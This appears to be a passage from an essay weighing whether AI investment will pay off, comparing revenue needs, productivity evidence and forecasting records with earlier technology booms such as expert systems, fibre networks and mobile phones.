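Goldman Sachs estimates that companies will invest $765 billion in AI in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, depreciation is $153 billion a year and the first year's return is about $77 billion. What companies build in 2026 therefore has to bring in about $230 billion in its first year, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. If the equipment lasts ten years, the figure falls to $153 billion. Goldman Sachs expects investment to rise to $1.6 trillion a year by 2031, and each year's building adds to the revenue required.

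The $45 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in the spring is well short of $230 billion, but they are only two companies, and the big technology firms also use AI in their own products. Growth could close the gap quickly. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold in 2025, and a second year of growth at that rate would bring it to about $146 billion. It would then need to grow by less than 60% to reach $230 billion. But early growth is a poor guide to where a market will level off, so nobody can be sure that revenue will keep up with the spending.

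Prices add to the uncertainty. According to West Virginia University's *From the AI Frontier (without the hype)* (2026), Anthropic was rationing access to its Claude models in August 2026 because it had run out of computing power, while technology shares fell as investors considered how cheap Chinese models had become. Demand can exceed supply while competition reduces the profit on each unit, so the customers' demand and the investors' worry may both have been justified.

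### Productivity

The evidence that AI raises productivity comes mostly from individual tasks. Wang and Chen cite one study in which ChatGPT helped people do professional writing faster and better, and another in which an AI assistant made customer support staff more productive, especially those with less experience. However, using AI for tasks beyond its abilities could make people's work worse. Gains on single tasks also don't automatically become profits, and customers may keep much of the benefit.

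Companies that try AI also don't always gain from it. According to figures Senator cites, 78% of organisations use AI for at least one function, but 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects are failing. The first figure is as loose as the claim that most Fortune 500 companies were using AI in 1993, since a single use is enough to count. Together, though, the two figures fit the old pattern in which companies buy a technology quickly and take years to reorganise around it.

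### The case for using the old base rates

The people making forecasts have much the same incentives as before. Wang and Chen warn about firms whose valuations rest on raising more money later rather than on current profits. Such a firm needs investors to keep believing in rapid growth, and Toby Lenk of eToys was in a similar position. This incentive doesn't show that the firm's forecasts are wrong.

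Several rich companies are also building for the same expected demand, which is partly why the fibre companies built too much. Belief in AI's importance can make this worse. Fisher and Severini argue that people who think superintelligence is inevitable feel great pressure to reach it first, which could lead a company to invest even when it expects a poor return.

The record applies mainly to claims about the AI boom's winners and returns. It also applies to predictions of when AI will have wider effects, because companies still have to change how they work, and to any revenue forecast for 2030 or later. In the earlier booms, fewer than a third of forecasts made more than three years ahead came within a factor of two. Much of the present spending will pay off only if such long-range forecasts are right.

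### The case against

People can now measure what AI does. In 1982 ICOT's planners had no conversational machine to test, so they could only guess when one would exist. The forecasters of late 2024 started from published scores and recent trends, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. That finding supports capability forecasts for the next year or two more than longer ones, because a test often stops being informative once models come close to a perfect score.

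AI also has far more customers than expert systems ever did. More than a billion people use it. The whole AI industry had sales of about $400 million in 1990, and by the spring of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in that much, adjusted for inflation, in little more than a week. A sudden collapse in use therefore seems much less likely than it was for expert systems, whose vendors had sold mostly to curious early customers. In this respect AI looks more like mobile phones, for which most forecasts of adoption were too low.

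The third difference is that AI contributes more directly to its own improvement than any of the four earlier technologies did. Models write most of the code at the leading companies, and if they speed up research enough, forecasts based on past trends will be too low.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *AI 2027* projected that AI would make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, but its authors later found that the real speed-up was behind schedule. In one controlled trial, experienced programmers took longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later reported that AI made them about twice as fast at coding, but research as a whole sped up less because experiments also need computing power. Some of the gain may only offset the growing difficulty of research. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity in general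 halves about every 13 years as the easier discoveries run out.

These differences are good reasons to expect AI's capabilities, adoption and near-term revenue to exceed what the record of expert systems would suggest. They help much less in deciding whether to buy AI shares, because companies can do badly even when the technology they invest in spreads faster than forecast. The number of mobile phone subscribers exceeded almost every forecast, yet some companies that won third-generation licences never ran their own networks.
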